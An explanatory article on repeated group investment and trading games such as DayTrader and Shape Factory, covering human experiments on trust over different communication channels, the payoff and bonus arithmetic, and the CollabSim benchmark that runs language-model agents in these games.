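# Repeated Investment and Trading Games as Tests of Cooperation Among Language-Model Agents

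## What is a repeated group investment game, and why is it given to language models?

A repeated group investment game is a laboratory experiment in which the same few players decide in each round how much money to invest for themselves and how much to put into a shared pool. The pool pays well if everyone contributes, but a player who contributes alone gets a poor return. Since at least the 1990s, researchers have used such games to study whether people who work at a distance come to trust one another. Some now run them with language models as players.

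The best-known game of this kind in research on remote work is DayTrader. Bos, Olson and colleagues (2002) ran it with groups of three people in *Effects of Four Computer-Mediated Communications Channels on Trust Development*. Each player receives 30 tokens at the start of a round and divides them between a private investment and a group investment. The private investment pays back double, whatever the other players do. The experimenters triple the tokens in the group investment and split them equally among all three players, including anyone who put in nothing. If all three players invest all their tokens privately, each finishes the round with 60, compared with 90 if they all put everything in the group investment. But if one player invests privately while the other two put everything in the group investment, that player finishes with 120 and the other two get 60 each, the same as if all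 three had invested privately. The game lasts 30 rounds, with a discussion after every fifth.

Economists and psychologists call this kind of situation a social dilemma, in which each player gains by holding back, but all do worse if everyone does. Rocco and Warglien (1996), in *Computer Mediated Communication and the Emergence of "Electronic Opportunism"*, use a stricter definition from the psychologist Robyn Dawes, which requires that a player earn more by defecting whatever the others do, and that everyone be better off when everybody cooperates. Three-player DayTrader meets both conditions. It is also a public goods game, a social dilemma in which the experimenter multiplies the contributions to a pool and shares the result equally among all players, whether or not they contributed. A player defects by investing privately, or by contributing less than the players agreed or expected, while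 others contribute. The shortfall can be as small as a couple of tokens.

Repeating the game lets a player's choices affect how others treat them later, which cannot happen in a single round. Over 30 rounds with the same partners, a player who invests little in round 6 may find the pool empty in round 7. The group can also agree on a non-binding plan in one discussion and argue in the next about who broke it.

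Language models play the game entirely through text. A language-model agent is a language model that repeatedly receives a description of a situation and returns an action or a message. In DayTrader, the description covers the rules, the agent's balance and what the other players have done, and the action is a private or group investment of some amount. A session is one complete play of a game by one group.

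Researchers have also given agents Shape Factory, a trading game from the same tradition that has a market instead of a pool. *Through the Lens of Human-Human Collaboration* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which each player specializes in one shape and pays more to make any other. In one set-up, the specialty shape costs $15 to make and other shapes cost $45. Players earn money by filling orders for shapes, and their orders never include their own specialty. A player who makes circles at $15 and a player who needs a circle therefore both gain from a sale at, say, $30. The seller still wants a higher price and the buyer a lower one, and because more than one player has each specialty, a buyer who dislikes an offer can try someone else.

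### Where the games come from

Both games come from research on how people work together through computers. DayTrader had a forerunner at the University of Trento in Italy. In *Cooperative Efforts in Electronic Contexts*, Rocco (1996) had groups of six play 28 rounds of a dilemma that Elinor Ostrom and colleagues had designed. The groups paused for discussion after rounds 10, 15 and 20. Some talked face to face, some used an email list, and some used email after doing a group exercise in person the day before. Cooperation collapsed only in the groups that had never met.

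In the Trento game, Rocco and Warglien had players choose between a market with a fixed return and a shared market whose total return falls once the group has put in too much. Selfish players therefore over-invest in the shared market, whereas in DayTrader they under-invest in it. The Trento players also had to work out the best total investment, and all three face-to-face groups first agreed on the wrong one. DayTrader players have much less to work out, because the group earns most when everyone puts in everything. Rocco had moved to the University of Michigan by the time she returned to the subject in a paper at CHI 98, the 1998 conference on human-computer interaction. The paper covered how trust fails over electronic channels and how an early meeting in person can repair it. DayTrader came from the same university four years later.

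Bos and colleagues tested whether richer channels than email would produce more cooperation. They recruited 198 people and had each group of three hold its discussions in person, by video, by telephone or by text chat. Text chat produced the least cooperation, and text is usually the only channel that language-model agents have. Bos and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable because one expects well of others, and each token a player puts in the pool makes that player vulnerable by a small, countable amount. Other researchers adapted the game. For example, Scissors, Gill and Gergle (2008), in *Linguistic Mimicry and Trust in Text-Based CMC*, had 26 pairs play a two-person version over instant messages to see whether partners who trust each other come to share vocabulary.

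Shape Factory began as a way to study workplaces where some people share an office and others dial in. In *In-group/out-group effects in distributed teams*, Bos, Shami and colleagues (2004) put five players together and five on their own, and had all ten buy and sell shapes to form strings. A shape stood for a person's particular skill and a string for a joint project. The experimenters wanted to see who traded with whom, and the players did split into an office group and a remote group. Bos, Olson and colleagues (2009), in *Subgroup biases in partially-distributed collaboration*, used a ten-person game under the name Shape Factory for the same purpose. Neither study set out to measure how cooperative any individual was, so using the game to do that is fairly new.

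In a project led by researchers at Northeastern University, Yao and colleagues introduced language models to these games with a platform they presented at the CHI conference in April 2026. People and agents can play the same game on it, and agents receive the same information and choose from the same actions as a person would. The team tested it on Shape Factory, with one person and five agents in each session, and on a group decision task. For DayTrader, they only described how to configure the platform. Three of the researchers later worked on *CollabSim* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, June 2026), in which every player is a language model.

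### Why researchers reuse them

The case for reuse rests largely on an analogy between agents and remote coworkers. Yao and colleagues argue that both work through structured channels such as text, without the facial expressions and tone of voice that help people in a room read one another. If the channel causes some of remote teams' problems, agents may have the same problems, and researchers can compare them with decades of experiments.

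Yao and colleagues concede that the analogy has limits, and they name differences in accountability, in how knowledge is grounded and in whether an identity persists over time. These differences seem especially important in an investment game, because a remote colleague who cheats still has to work with the same people next month, while an agent usually doesn't. A language model also keeps none of its winnings, whereas Bos and colleagues paid their players one cent a token, and most went home with between $20 and $30. Any interest the model has in its balance comes from its training and the instructions in its prompt, so the wording of the prompt is part of the incentive.

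Researchers also have a practical reason to use these games, because developers increasingly divide software, research and web tasks among several agents. Chen and colleagues collect evidence that such teams often fail even though the individual agents could do the work. Agents misread their partners' intentions, lose track of progress on the shared task, and leave misunderstandings uncorrected. They also have difficulty weighing their own payoff against the group's, which is the failure that DayTrader isolates. A benchmark that scores only the finished product would give all these failures the same low score.

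A game separates them by recording each investment as a number for a particular player and round. The experimenter can also restrict messages or enlarge the group without changing the other rules. Rocco and Warglien gave a similar reason in 1996 for working in a laboratory, arguing that too many things vary at once in a real organisation to isolate the effect of email. Experiments with agents are also easier to repeat because no one has to recruit 198 students, although Chen and colleagues note that cost still limited how many models and designs they could test.

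### What CollabSim does

CollabSim provides a program for running such experiments and a first set of results. Its stated aim is to assess what Chen and colleagues call collaborative competence, which is the capacity to establish common ground, keep a shared understanding of the task, balance individual and collective incentives, and repair misunderstandings. Two of its four tasks, DayTrader and Shape Factory, involve money and competing interests. In the other two, agents gain nothing by holding back. In Hidden Profile they pool scattered facts about job candidates, and in the Map Task one agent guides a partner along a route that the partner cannot see.

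On each turn, the program sends an agent its view of the game, the agent returns an action, and the program checks that the action is legal and updates the state. The program then prompts the agent to assess the situation, say what it thinks the others are trying to do, and describe what it plans to do next. The log holds both what agents did and what they reported thinking, but Chen and colleagues warn that these reports may not match the process that produced the decision.

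CollabSim's DayTrader rules are close to the original. The private investment still doubles and the pool still triples, over 30 rounds with a discussion after every fifth. But agents start with $200 and can make only one investment per round, private or group, whereas people could divide their tokens between the two. The human game also paid a bonus every five rounds to whoever had earned the most, while CollabSim pays one after every round from the second onwards.

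Chen and colleagues tested four models. Qwen3.6-35B and Llama 4 Maverick have openly available weights; GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet are proprietary. They built two kinds of agent from each:

- A persona-based agent receives the task instructions and an invented personal profile. The profile gives an age group, a gender, an education, an occupation and an income, plus a high or low level on each of five personality traits, all written up as a short paragraph.
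- A theory-informed agent also receives about a page of advice drawn from research on human collaboration. The advice is to confirm what both sides have understood, to state the shared goal, to find out who knows what, and to write clearly and truthfully. It never mentions investments or pools, though one line does tell the agent to communicate as "a genuine cooperative partner".

They then ran DayTrader with groups of three, six or nine agents. In one condition, an agent had to let at least five actions pass between its messages. Shape Factory groups had six, eight or ten agents. One condition had a similar limit on messages, and another gave agents a dashboard showing one another's money and progress.

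### What a score could mean

The results are hard to read as a ranking of how cooperative the models are, partly because they depend on the prompt. CollabSim instructs DayTrader agents to maximise their personal balance and to behave like a real participant "pursuing personal profit". An agent that never invests in the pool may understand its partners perfectly well and simply be following that instruction, in which case its score reveals little about its competence. An agent that invests heavily in the pool may be following the same instruction, having judged that 30 rounds of mutual contribution will earn more than 30 rounds of doubling. The score also changes greatly with the text around the game. In three-player groups with identical payoffs, Claude 4.6 Sonnet agents sent none of their investments to the pool when given only a persona, and 83.1% when also given the page of advice.

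Researchers who ran these games with people had related doubts. Scissors, Gill and colleagues (2009), in *In CMC We Trust*, point out that if two partners agree to invest 60 tokens each and one quietly invests 58 to win the bonus, the pair's earnings are still high even though one has cheated the other. They also found that many pairs never realised that investing everything was the best plan, so a modest contribution could reflect a misunderstanding of the rules rather than a lack of trust. Riegelsberger, Sasse and McCarthy (2003), in *The researcher's dilemma*, object more broadly to treating cooperation rates as levels of trust, because games in which everyone moves at once model only very specific trust situations.

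An experimenter can assume that human players bring some habits of trust and suspicion into the laboratory. It is less clear what tendencies a language model has, or whether they would persist in a game with different wording and stakes. A high score may therefore show that the agent is cooperative, or it may only reflect the particular prompt and payoff table.

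## How do the payoffs and the bonus shape the choice?

In the 2002 version of DayTrader, a player who puts g of their 30 tokens in the pool earns this much in the round:

2 × (30 − g) + (3/N) × G

N is the number of players and G is the total in the pool, including the player's own g tokens. The first term is the private investment, which doubles, and the second is an equal share of the tripled pool.

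A player who moves one token from the private investment to the pool gives up 2 tokens and gets back 3/N, the marginal return. With three players that return is 1, so the player loses one token, however much the other two contribute. But each of the other two also receives a token, so the group gets 3 tokens instead of 2. This is why three full contributors earn 90 tokens each and three private investors only 60, while a lone defector gets 120.

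The dilemma holds for any group of two or more players, not just three. Each unit a player contributes returns 3/N to that player, which is less than the 2 returned by private investment, so an individual earns more by investing privately. The group earns more when everyone contributes fully, because contributions are tripled while private investments are only doubled.

Over 30 rounds, each player earns 2,700 tokens from investments if everyone cooperates fully and 1,800 if everyone invests privately. At a cent a token, the difference is $9. This gain is fairly small by the standards of public goods games. *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments* (Andreoni, 1995) used groups of five in which a token kept was worth one cent and a token contributed paid half a cent to every member. Contributors recovered half of what the private option would have paid, as in three-player DayTrader. But full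 contribution earned a group two and a half times as much as no contribution, compared with one and a half times in DayTrader.

### What the bonus adds

These sums leave out the bonus for the top earner. Bos and colleagues set it at 90 tokens every five rounds, split between players who tied. If three players contribute everything for five rounds, each earns 450 tokens from investments and 30 from the bonus, or 480 in total.

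Now suppose one player holds back a single token in one round. That player earns 451 tokens from investments, and the other two earn 449 each. That two-token lead wins the whole bonus, so the player finishes with 541 and the others stay at 449. Holding back the token gains the player 61 tokens, 60 of them from the bonus, and loses each partner 31. The group's total falls by only one token, from 1,440 to 1,439.

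A player can therefore get most of the gain from cheating by cheating only slightly. A player who invests all 30 tokens privately in one round, while the others keep contributing, finishes the five rounds with 570. Holding back one token brings in about two-thirds of that gain and is much harder to notice or prove. The pool pays each player 89 instead of 90 in that round, so each partner can tell that someone held back a token but not which of the other two players did it.

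Cheating can still be profitable when the other players retaliate. A round in which everyone invests privately costs each player 30 tokens compared with full cooperation, so a gain of 61 tokens from cheating covers the loss from two such rounds. The bonus also encourages players to undercut each other. A player who expects a partner to hold back one token can win the bonus by holding back two, which gives the partner a reason to hold back three. Bos and colleagues call the bonus a windfall for players who contribute a little less than the others, and cite it as one reason defection was a constant threat in their groups.

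### Why rank is a different incentive from earnings

The bonus depends on a player's rank within the group, not on how much the player earned. A group that cooperates fully and a group that never cooperates both receive 90 tokens, 30 per player, so cooperation cannot increase the group's bonus. A player can also receive a larger bonus than someone in another group who earned more. Suppose all three players invest privately for five rounds, except that one of them puts a single token in the pool once. The other two finish with 301 tokens each from investments and split the bonus, receiving 45 each. A player in a fully cooperative group earns 450 from investments but receives a bonus of 30.

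Contributing also always worsens a player's rank. Every player gets the same return from a token in the pool, but only the contributor gave up 2 tokens for it, so the contributor falls 2 tokens behind each of the others, whatever the size of the group.

Andreoni tested the extreme case by paying some people according to rank alone. His participants played ten rounds, with new partners each round so that nobody could build a reputation. Some kept what they earned in the game. Others were paid only for how their earnings ranked in their group of five, from 95 cents for first to 65 cents for last. Paying by rank makes the game zero-sum, because one person can move up only if another moves down. People who kept their earnings contributed 44% of their tokens on average, and people paid by rank contributed 13%.

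Andreoni also ran a condition in which people were still paid their ordinary earnings but saw their rank after each round. They contributed 23%, so the information alone roughly halved contributions. He wanted to find out how much apparent cooperation comes from confusion about the rules, and he notes that seeing one's rank might clear up confusion or distract people from helping one another.

DayTrader's bonus is a much milder incentive than payment by rank. It makes up about 6% of what a fully cooperative group earns over five rounds. But a prize for the top earner draws attention to who is ahead, and Andreoni's result suggests that this could reduce contributions more than one would expect from the size of the prize.

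### How later human versions changed the bonus

*MultiView* (Nguyen and Canny, 2007) adapted DayTrader to study video meetings between two small teams. Each round, each team had 60 credits to save or put in a joint fund. The fund gained 50% on average, and the teams split it equally. If both teams invested everything, each earned 90 credits, compared with 60 if both saved everything. A team that saved while the other invested earned 105 and left the other with 45.

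After every five rounds, they invested a bonus of 60 credits in the same market and divided the proceeds in proportion to what each team had earned, rather than giving everything to a single winner. This removes most of the reward for a small cheat. If two teams normally invest everything and one holds back a single credit once, at average market returns it gains a quarter of a credit directly and about a twentieth of a credit from the bonus. In the 2002 game, the corresponding cheat moved 60 tokens of bonus. Even a team that saves all 60 credits for one round gains only about 3 credits of bonus, on top of 15 from the investment itself.

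Scissors and colleagues brought back a winner-takes-all bonus, now larger, in their 2008 game for pairs. Each partner had 60 tokens a round. Private tokens doubled, and the pool tripled before the two partners split it, so the marginal return was 1.5. Each partner earned 180 if both contributed everything and 120 if both kept everything private. A lone defector earned 210 and left the partner with 90. These payoffs are twice Nguyen and Canny's, so the basic temptation to defect was the same.

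The bonus was 200 tokens every five rounds. Partners who contributed everything could expect 1,000 tokens each over five rounds, including half the bonus. A partner who held back one token in one round would finish with 1,100.5. Nearly all of the extra 100.5 tokens would come from the other half of the bonus.

Scissors and colleagues made two changes that made such a cheat hard to detect. First, they did not tell players who had won a bonus until the game was over. In the 2002 game, a player who expected to tie and then received no bonus had good evidence of cheating. Second, they added random market noise of up to 3 tokens in either direction. A player who invests 58 tokens instead of 60 lowers the partner's return by 3 tokens, which the partner could attribute to the market.

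Nguyen and Canny used much stronger noise. The return on their joint investment could range from a 50% loss to a 150% gain, and they forbade the teams to tell each other exact figures. They wanted players to rely more on the conversation, since a poor return could mean either a bad market or a dishonest partner. The noise also protects cheats more than honest players. With exact payouts, a group that has agreed to contribute everything can check each round whether everyone did. With noise, a player must decide how much bad luck to tolerate before retaliating, and tolerating too much or too little is costly.

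### What CollabSim changes

CollabSim has neither the noise nor the hidden bonus. It differs from the 2002 rules mainly in how agents stake their money and how often they can win the bonus.

An agent makes only one investment per round, so it cannot put most of its stake in the pool and keep back a little. Its money also carries over between rounds, whereas the human players received new tokens each round. Without a limit on the stake, private doubling alone would turn the starting $200 into more than $200 billion in 30 rounds, so the program must impose a limit. Chen and colleagues list bounds of $15 and $100 among DayTrader's settings, but they call them limits on the "trade price", a term from Shape Factory.

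A $100 limit fits the results of groups that never used the pool. Three agents who each double $100 in every round and share all the bonuses would finish with $4,070, and the highest average that Chen and colleagues report for such a group is $3,850. Three of their averages for larger groups are too high for that limit: $9,685 and $13,402 with six agents, and $15,005 with nine. If every agent put $100 in the pool in all 30 rounds, the average would be about $6,600 with six agents and $6,500 with nine. Either those agents could stake more than $100 or the program paid out differently from the published rules. The sums below assume a $100 stake, and a different stake would change every amount except the bonus in proportion.

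The $90 bonus comes every round from the second onwards, so a session has 29 bonuses, compared with six for the human groups. The bonus is also larger relative to what a player can invest, since the human players competed for 90 tokens over five rounds in which each received 150. The timing probably matters more than the size, because an agent that defects can collect the bonus in the same round, before any partner can react, while a person who defected in the first round of a block gave the others four rounds to respond before anyone won the bonus.

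Suppose three agents have each been putting $100 in the pool and one of them switches to the private investment. It receives $200 from that investment and $200 as its share of the smaller pool, for a total of $400 instead of the $300 it would have received by cooperating. It also takes the whole $90 bonus instead of a third of it, so it gains $160 in that round by defecting. The other two each receive $200 from the pool and no bonus, $130 less than before.

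The small cheat from the human game may also work here. An agent that invests $99 while its two partners invest $100 keeps one dollar but loses one dollar of return, so it gains nothing before the bonus, and each partner ends up a dollar worse off. The agent that held back wins the whole $90 bonus if the program ranks agents by profit, but all three tie if it ranks them by the money the investments pay out. Chen and colleagues specify only that the bonus goes to the highest earnings in the round, which could mean either.

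### What happens when the group grows

Chen and colleagues keep the multiplier at 3 for groups of three, six and nine. A larger group divides the tripled pool among more agents, so the marginal return falls from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0.33. The table gives the consequences for one round at a stake of $100 when the program is paying the bonus and, except in the last row, all the other agents contribute.

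| | 3 agents | 6 agents | 9 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to an agent on one more dollar in the pool | $1.00 | $0.50 | $0.33 |
| Gain from defecting alone, before the bonus | $100 | $150 | $167 |
| Extra bonus from defecting alone | $60 | $75 | $80 |
| Total gain from defecting alone | $160 | $225 | $247 |
| Loss to each of the other agents, bonus included | $130 | $65 | $43 |
| Loss on $100 if no one else contributes, before the bonus | $0 | $50 | $67 |

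Each agent earns $100 more per round when everyone contributes than when everyone invests privately, whatever the size of the group. But the gain from defecting grows by about half as the group goes from three agents to nine, and contributing alone becomes riskier. In a group of three, a lone contributor gets its $100 back and only misses the chance to double it. In a group of nine, it loses two-thirds of the stake.

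Coordination also gets harder as the group grows. Before the bonus, contributing pays better than universal private investment only if more than two-thirds of the agents contribute. That means all three agents in a group of three and at least seven in a group of nine. The larger group can therefore come out ahead even with two defectors, but seven agents have to rely on one another, and each defection reduces the others' payoffs by less and is easier to overlook.

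So if cooperation falls as CollabSim's groups grow, the cause could be the number of partners, the lower marginal return, or both. Economists have tried to separate the two. Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, found that larger groups of people did worse when the marginal return fell as the group grew, as it does in CollabSim. Isaac et al., in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, later tested groups of 4 to 100 people and rejected the common view that larger groups necessarily provide less. *Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of the Punishment Mechanism* reports that, in that experiment, groups of 40 and 100 did better than groups of 4 and 10 when the marginal return was held at 0.3, but size made no significant difference when it was held at 0.75.

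The private return is 1 in those experiments and 2 in DayTrader. On the experiments' scale, CollabSim's marginal returns are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.17, so the returns in its larger groups are below even those in the low condition. Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton (2013), in *Cooperation in Small Groups*, studied group sizes much closer to CollabSim's and also found that groups of eight cooperated more than groups of four when the marginal return was low and the same for both sizes.

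Chen and colleagues could have kept the marginal return at 1 by raising the multiplier to 6 for six agents and 9 for nine. But full cooperation would then have paid six or nine times the stake, while the private investment still only doubled it. In this kind of public goods game, the marginal return and the reward for full cooperation cannot both stay constant as the group grows. Running both versions would at least show how much of any decline comes from the lower marginal return.

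### Why the last round matters

This analysis covers a single round, but players also have to consider what their partners will do next. If two partners respond to a defection by never contributing again, an agent that defects in round 10 gains $160 immediately but loses $100 in each of the remaining 20 rounds. An agent that expects this response would therefore expect to end up with less money by defecting that early.

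A known last round weakens this threat. CollabSim's prompt states that the game lasts 30 rounds. In round 30 nobody can punish a defector later, so a player who cares only about money invests privately. In round 29, players can foresee that everyone will defect in round 30 whatever they do now, so private investment is again the better choice. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Economists call this argument backward induction, and it implies that purely selfish players should never cooperate, even though they would all earn more if they did.

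The conclusion depends on strong assumptions. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, studied a two-player game in which each player either cooperates or defects. They accept that the argument holds if both players are selfish and rational, each knows this, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. They wanted to explain why people in experiments often cooperate for many rounds anyway.

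In their explanation, one player thinks there is a small chance that the other is a "tit-for-tat" player, who cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. This gives a selfish partner a reason to behave like a tit-for-tat player. Its first unprovoked defection would reveal that it is selfish, and both would then defect until the end. With many rounds left, the selfish partner would lose more from this than it could gain from a single defection, so it keeps cooperating. The first player does well by cooperating too. Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit, which depends on the payoffs and the chance of facing a tit-for-tat player, but not on the length of the game. In a long enough game, therefore, the players cooperate most of the time and defect only near the end.

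The 2008 pair game fits the model of Kreps and colleagues if each partner invests all or nothing and we ignore the bonus and the noise. With a 10% chance that the partner plays tit for tat, their formula rules out defection, in the equilibria that are best for the players, only while more than 53 rounds remain, so it doesn't rule out defection at any point in a 28-round game. With a 50% chance, the threshold falls to 13 rounds. However, Kreps and colleagues say that their bounds are loose, and they describe a case in which defection should appear only in the last round.

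Cooperation can last until near the end even when both players know that neither plays tit for tat, as long as one of them is unsure whether the other knows it. Kreps and colleagues also find that cooperation can last when players suspect that their partner enjoys mutual cooperation, but only if both have this suspicion, and even then the game has other equilibria in which cooperation does not last. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the reputation model directly and concluded that it appears to predict play well.

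Uncertainty about the end of the game can have a similar effect. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that even a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds makes cooperation possible. Nguyen and Canny did not tell their teams how many rounds they would play, and Scissors and colleagues added three rounds after the last discussion so that pairs could not guess when the game would stop.

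CollabSim's payoffs can be used to calculate how likely another round would have to be for cooperation to pay. Suppose that each round has the same chance of being followed by another, and that after any defection everyone invests privately for the rest of the game. With three agents staking $100, cooperation pays if that chance is at least 62%. With nine agents, it has to be at least 71%, because defecting brings in more while losing cooperation still costs $100 a round. Without the bonus, the minimum for three agents would be only 50%.

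Philosophers have questioned whether backward induction works even for ideal players. The argument depends on players still expecting defection in the last rounds after a long run of cooperation. But such a run would be evidence that someone was not reasoning as the argument requires. Sobel (1993), in *Backward-Induction Arguments*, defends a version of the argument against this objection but thinks it has limited implications for ordinary, imperfect players.

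It is unclear which of these assumptions language-model agents satisfy. Every CollabSim agent knows when the game ends and is instructed to maximise its own balance, but it cannot learn from the DayTrader prompt that its partners have the same instruction. An agent that contributes in round 1 could therefore be perfectly selfish but unsure about the others, and one that contributes until round 29 and then defects could have been selfish all along.

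## How did people play these games?

People cooperated far more in DayTrader than backward induction predicts, but the amount depended on how they communicated. Bos and colleagues recruited 66 groups of three strangers, mostly students, with an average age of 23. Each group used one channel for all its discussions. Players could not exchange purely social information, so they had to judge their partners by what those partners said about the game and what they then did.

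The experimenters guaranteed each player at least $15, but this probably made little difference, because even players in a group that never cooperated would average $19.80.

Bos and colleagues measured cooperation by a group's total payoff, excluding the first five rounds, which came before any discussion. They compared 62 groups, 14 of them face to face and 16 each by video, telephone and text chat. The channel affected payoffs (F(3, 58) = 6.4, p < .01); differences this large would occur less than once in a hundred times if the channel had no effect. Text groups earned significantly less than groups in each of the other three channels, which did not differ significantly from one another.

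Even the text groups seem to have contributed a good deal to the pool. The vertical axis on the chart of average contributions by round starts at 40 tokens out of a possible 90, which suggests that no channel's average fell much below half.

### Slow starts and broken agreements

The groups also differed in how their cooperation changed over the game. Face-to-face groups cooperated at a high level from the first discussion onwards. Video and telephone groups started lower and caught up only later in the game, a pattern Bos and colleagues call delayed trust. In each of those two channels, the round number accounted for 17% of the variation in payoff. Text groups showed no significant improvement over the game.

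Some groups that weren't ready to contribute everything agreed on a smaller step, such as investing half their tokens for five rounds or raising their contributions on a schedule. Two of the 14 face-to-face groups, six of the 16 telephone groups and seven of the 16 text groups did this, but these numbers are too small to establish a difference. Other groups agreed not to cooperate at all for a round or more. No face-to-face group did so, while Bos and colleagues report that all 16 text groups did at some point. That count may be a misprint, because it seems inconsistent with their test of the difference between channels, which fell just short of significance.

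Agreements also weakened over time, with contributions peaking in the round right after each discussion and then falling until the next one. Typically, one player broke the agreement and the others quickly retaliated. The fall was steeper in groups that talked through a device than in face-to-face groups, even when Bos and colleagues excluded the text groups from the analysis. They call this fragile trust. Groups that talked by telephone could cooperate nearly as much as groups that met in person, but their agreements were easier to break.

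The bonus may explain part of this pattern, since a player who wanted to win it had good reason to defect late in a five-round block. But all the groups played for the same bonus, so it can't explain why the fall was steeper in some channels than in others. Contributions also dropped at the very end of the game, when players could no longer retaliate.

After the game, players rated statements such as "The other players in the game could be trusted". A group's payoff correlated with its average trust rating (0.53) and with players' ratings of their own trustworthiness (0.69). These figures support the idea that payoff is related to trust. However, players already knew the outcome when they answered, and people who have just earned a lot together may well call one another trustworthy for that reason.

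Bos and colleagues attribute the extra defections to a weaker awareness of other people, which lowers inhibitions about cheating them, but they did not measure this directly. They were surprised that video did no better than the telephone, since their video system had directional sound and allowed near eye contact, while the telephones were cheap consumer models. The result suggests that hearing a partner matters more than seeing one, at least in this game.

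### What players wrote to each other

Rocco analysed the messages from the Trento experiments, which show in more detail how written negotiation fails. Six groups used only email, three talked face to face, and three used email after meeting the day before. Email had some advantages. People using it took part more equally, proposed more solutions and found the best one sooner. A few people dominated the face-to-face discussions, and those groups settled on the first proposal.

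The email groups also reached agreements but couldn't keep them. Their conversations split into many threads with no leader, and members threatened to defect if anyone else did. After each discussion, one or two players broke the agreement, and then more and more of the others did too. Some groups became so frustrated that they explicitly agreed to stop cooperating. The face-to-face groups' rule, by contrast, was to keep cooperating even if someone defected.

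The groups that had met the day before wrote about "us" and "our interest", and cooperated steadily from the second discussion to the end. The experiment cannot separate the effect of meeting from that of the group exercise they did there. There were also only three such groups, too few to show much about how reliable the remedy is.

Later work suggests that people don't need to meet in person to get this benefit. *Trust without touch* (2002) reports that strangers who got acquainted over a network trusted each other much more than strangers who did nothing beforehand. Getting acquainted by text chat was nearly as good as meeting, and even seeing a picture helped. The poor result for text in DayTrader may therefore be partly due to the ban on social conversation.

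A more lifelike communication channel does not always increase trust. Olson and Olson's *i2i Trust in E-commerce* describes experiments in which converting text to speech had no effect on trust, and presenting the speech through an animated face reduced trust compared with text chat alone.

Scissors and colleagues (2008) collected 11,501 words of chat from 52 students working in pairs. They counted how often partners repeated each other's words and compared this with the number of rounds in which either partner invested less than they expected the other to.

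Each additional repetition within a chat was associated with about 10% fewer defections, while each additional repetition across chats was associated with about 10% more. This may be because players repeated different kinds of words. In the transcripts, partners within a chat tended to repeat words with some content, such as "agree" and "invest", while across chats they mostly repeated stock replies such as "yeah" and "okay". In one highly repetitive exchange, a player offered to invest around 40 tokens and threatened to invest nothing from then on if the partner contributed less. The partner repeated the figure and promised not to contribute less.

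This is fairly weak evidence. The result within chats has borderline statistical significance, and two of the five kinds of repetition that Scissors and colleagues tested showed no relationship with defection. They also acknowledge that they can't tell whether repeating a partner's words builds trust or trust leads people to repeat them.

### Trading blocs in Shape Factory

In the 2004 Shape Factory experiment, Bos and colleagues found that the five people who shared a room traded mostly with one another and excluded the five remote players. To the researchers' surprise, the remote players also formed a bloc, mainly because the people in the room ignored them while other remote players answered.

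The 2009 study found the same two blocs. The remote one appeared almost immediately after the first, and both grew stronger over time. But Bos and colleagues found that the remote players performed as well as those in the room, despite their technological disadvantage, so being left out of the larger social group did not necessarily cost them money.

Players could even do worse by staying within the room. In *'Collocation blindness' in partially distributed groups*, Bos, Olson and colleagues (2006) arranged the game so that the room had too many players with some skills and too few with others. Players whose skills were plentiful in the room did significantly worse because they paid too little attention to potential partners outside it. Remote players whose skills were scarce in the room did particularly well by charging high prices.

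In a further experiment, Bos, Olson, Cheshin and others moved some players into or out of the room about halfway through the game. Location affected trading more than past dealings did. Players who joined the room quickly found new partners there, while those who left tried to keep their old partners and failed.

These results are difficult to use as a baseline for CollabSim because its agents do not share rooms, and nothing else in its set-up corresponds to the division that produced the blocs. The human experiments still give reason for caution in interpreting trades. A player may ignore a good offer because of who made it, or charge a high price because the item is scarce. Neither choice is strong evidence of a player's general willingness to cooperate.

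### How DayTrader fits the wider record

In public goods games without discussion, people usually start by contributing a fair share of their money and contribute less as the game goes on. *Institutions and cooperation*, a meta-analysis of six decades of experiments, combines 2,340 average cooperation levels from studies with 229,528 participants, along with 909 effects from experiments that varied a feature of the game. Of the nine features it examines, communication and sanctions (rewards or punishments for what players do) raised cooperation most. People also cooperated more when their interests conflicted less. The evidence on group size was inconsistent.

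*The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015) found that face-to-face communication raised cooperation by 56 percentage points. The paper attributes about 74% of the increase to people working out whether their partner was the cooperative type and acting accordingly, rather than to promises or a feeling of closeness. This fits the slow start of DayTrader's video and telephone groups, who had fewer cues for judging a partner.

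But text does not always do worse than speech. In *Facebook-to-Facebook* (Abatayo, Lynham and Sherstyuk, 2015), groups of four played ten rounds of a public goods game, with 10 tokens per player each round. Players were then put in new groups, communicated once for ten minutes, and played ten more rounds. The table shows the average contribution before and after the break.

| Channel | Groups after the break | Tokens before | Tokens after |
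|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | 6 | 3.69 | 3.63 |
| Face to face | 10 | 3.85 | 9.89 |
| Facebook group | 8 | 3.49 | 9.14 |
| Anonymous text chat | 7 | 4.97 | 9.22 |

The three channels did not differ significantly, although with so few groups the experiment could have missed a modest difference. Of the 25 groups that talked, 23 contributed everything until the second-to-last round, with only occasional lapses. One of the two exceptions never discussed the game, and the other agreed to contribute everything but didn't.

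Abatayo and colleagues suggest that young adults have learned to communicate as well online as in person. They note that experiments before 2000 always found face-to-face talk far more effective than indirect communication, but some later studies found a smaller gap. That could explain why text worked so much better in Hawaii in 2015 than in Michigan in 2002.

Another possible explanation is the payoffs. Full contribution doubled a group's earnings in the 2015 game, a much larger gain than in DayTrader. The 2015 game also had no prize for the top earner, so a player who held back one token gained only half a token. A written promise may be enough to sustain cooperation when players gain so little by breaking it.

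Abatayo and colleagues also ran a trust game, in which one person can send up to $10 to another, the experimenters triple it, and the receiver decides how much to return. After a group discussion, the average amount sent rose from $5.55 to about $9, again with no significant difference between channels. The share that receivers returned did not change significantly. Discussion thus made senders more willing to risk their money without making receivers measurably more generous, so higher contributions don't necessarily show more goodwill.

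### What a human baseline for models would need

The 2002 text groups are the closest human comparison for CollabSim's groups of three, because they had the same number of players and rounds and also held their discussions in writing. They are still a poor benchmark, because Chen and colleagues changed the investment and bonus rules in ways that affect the temptation to defect.

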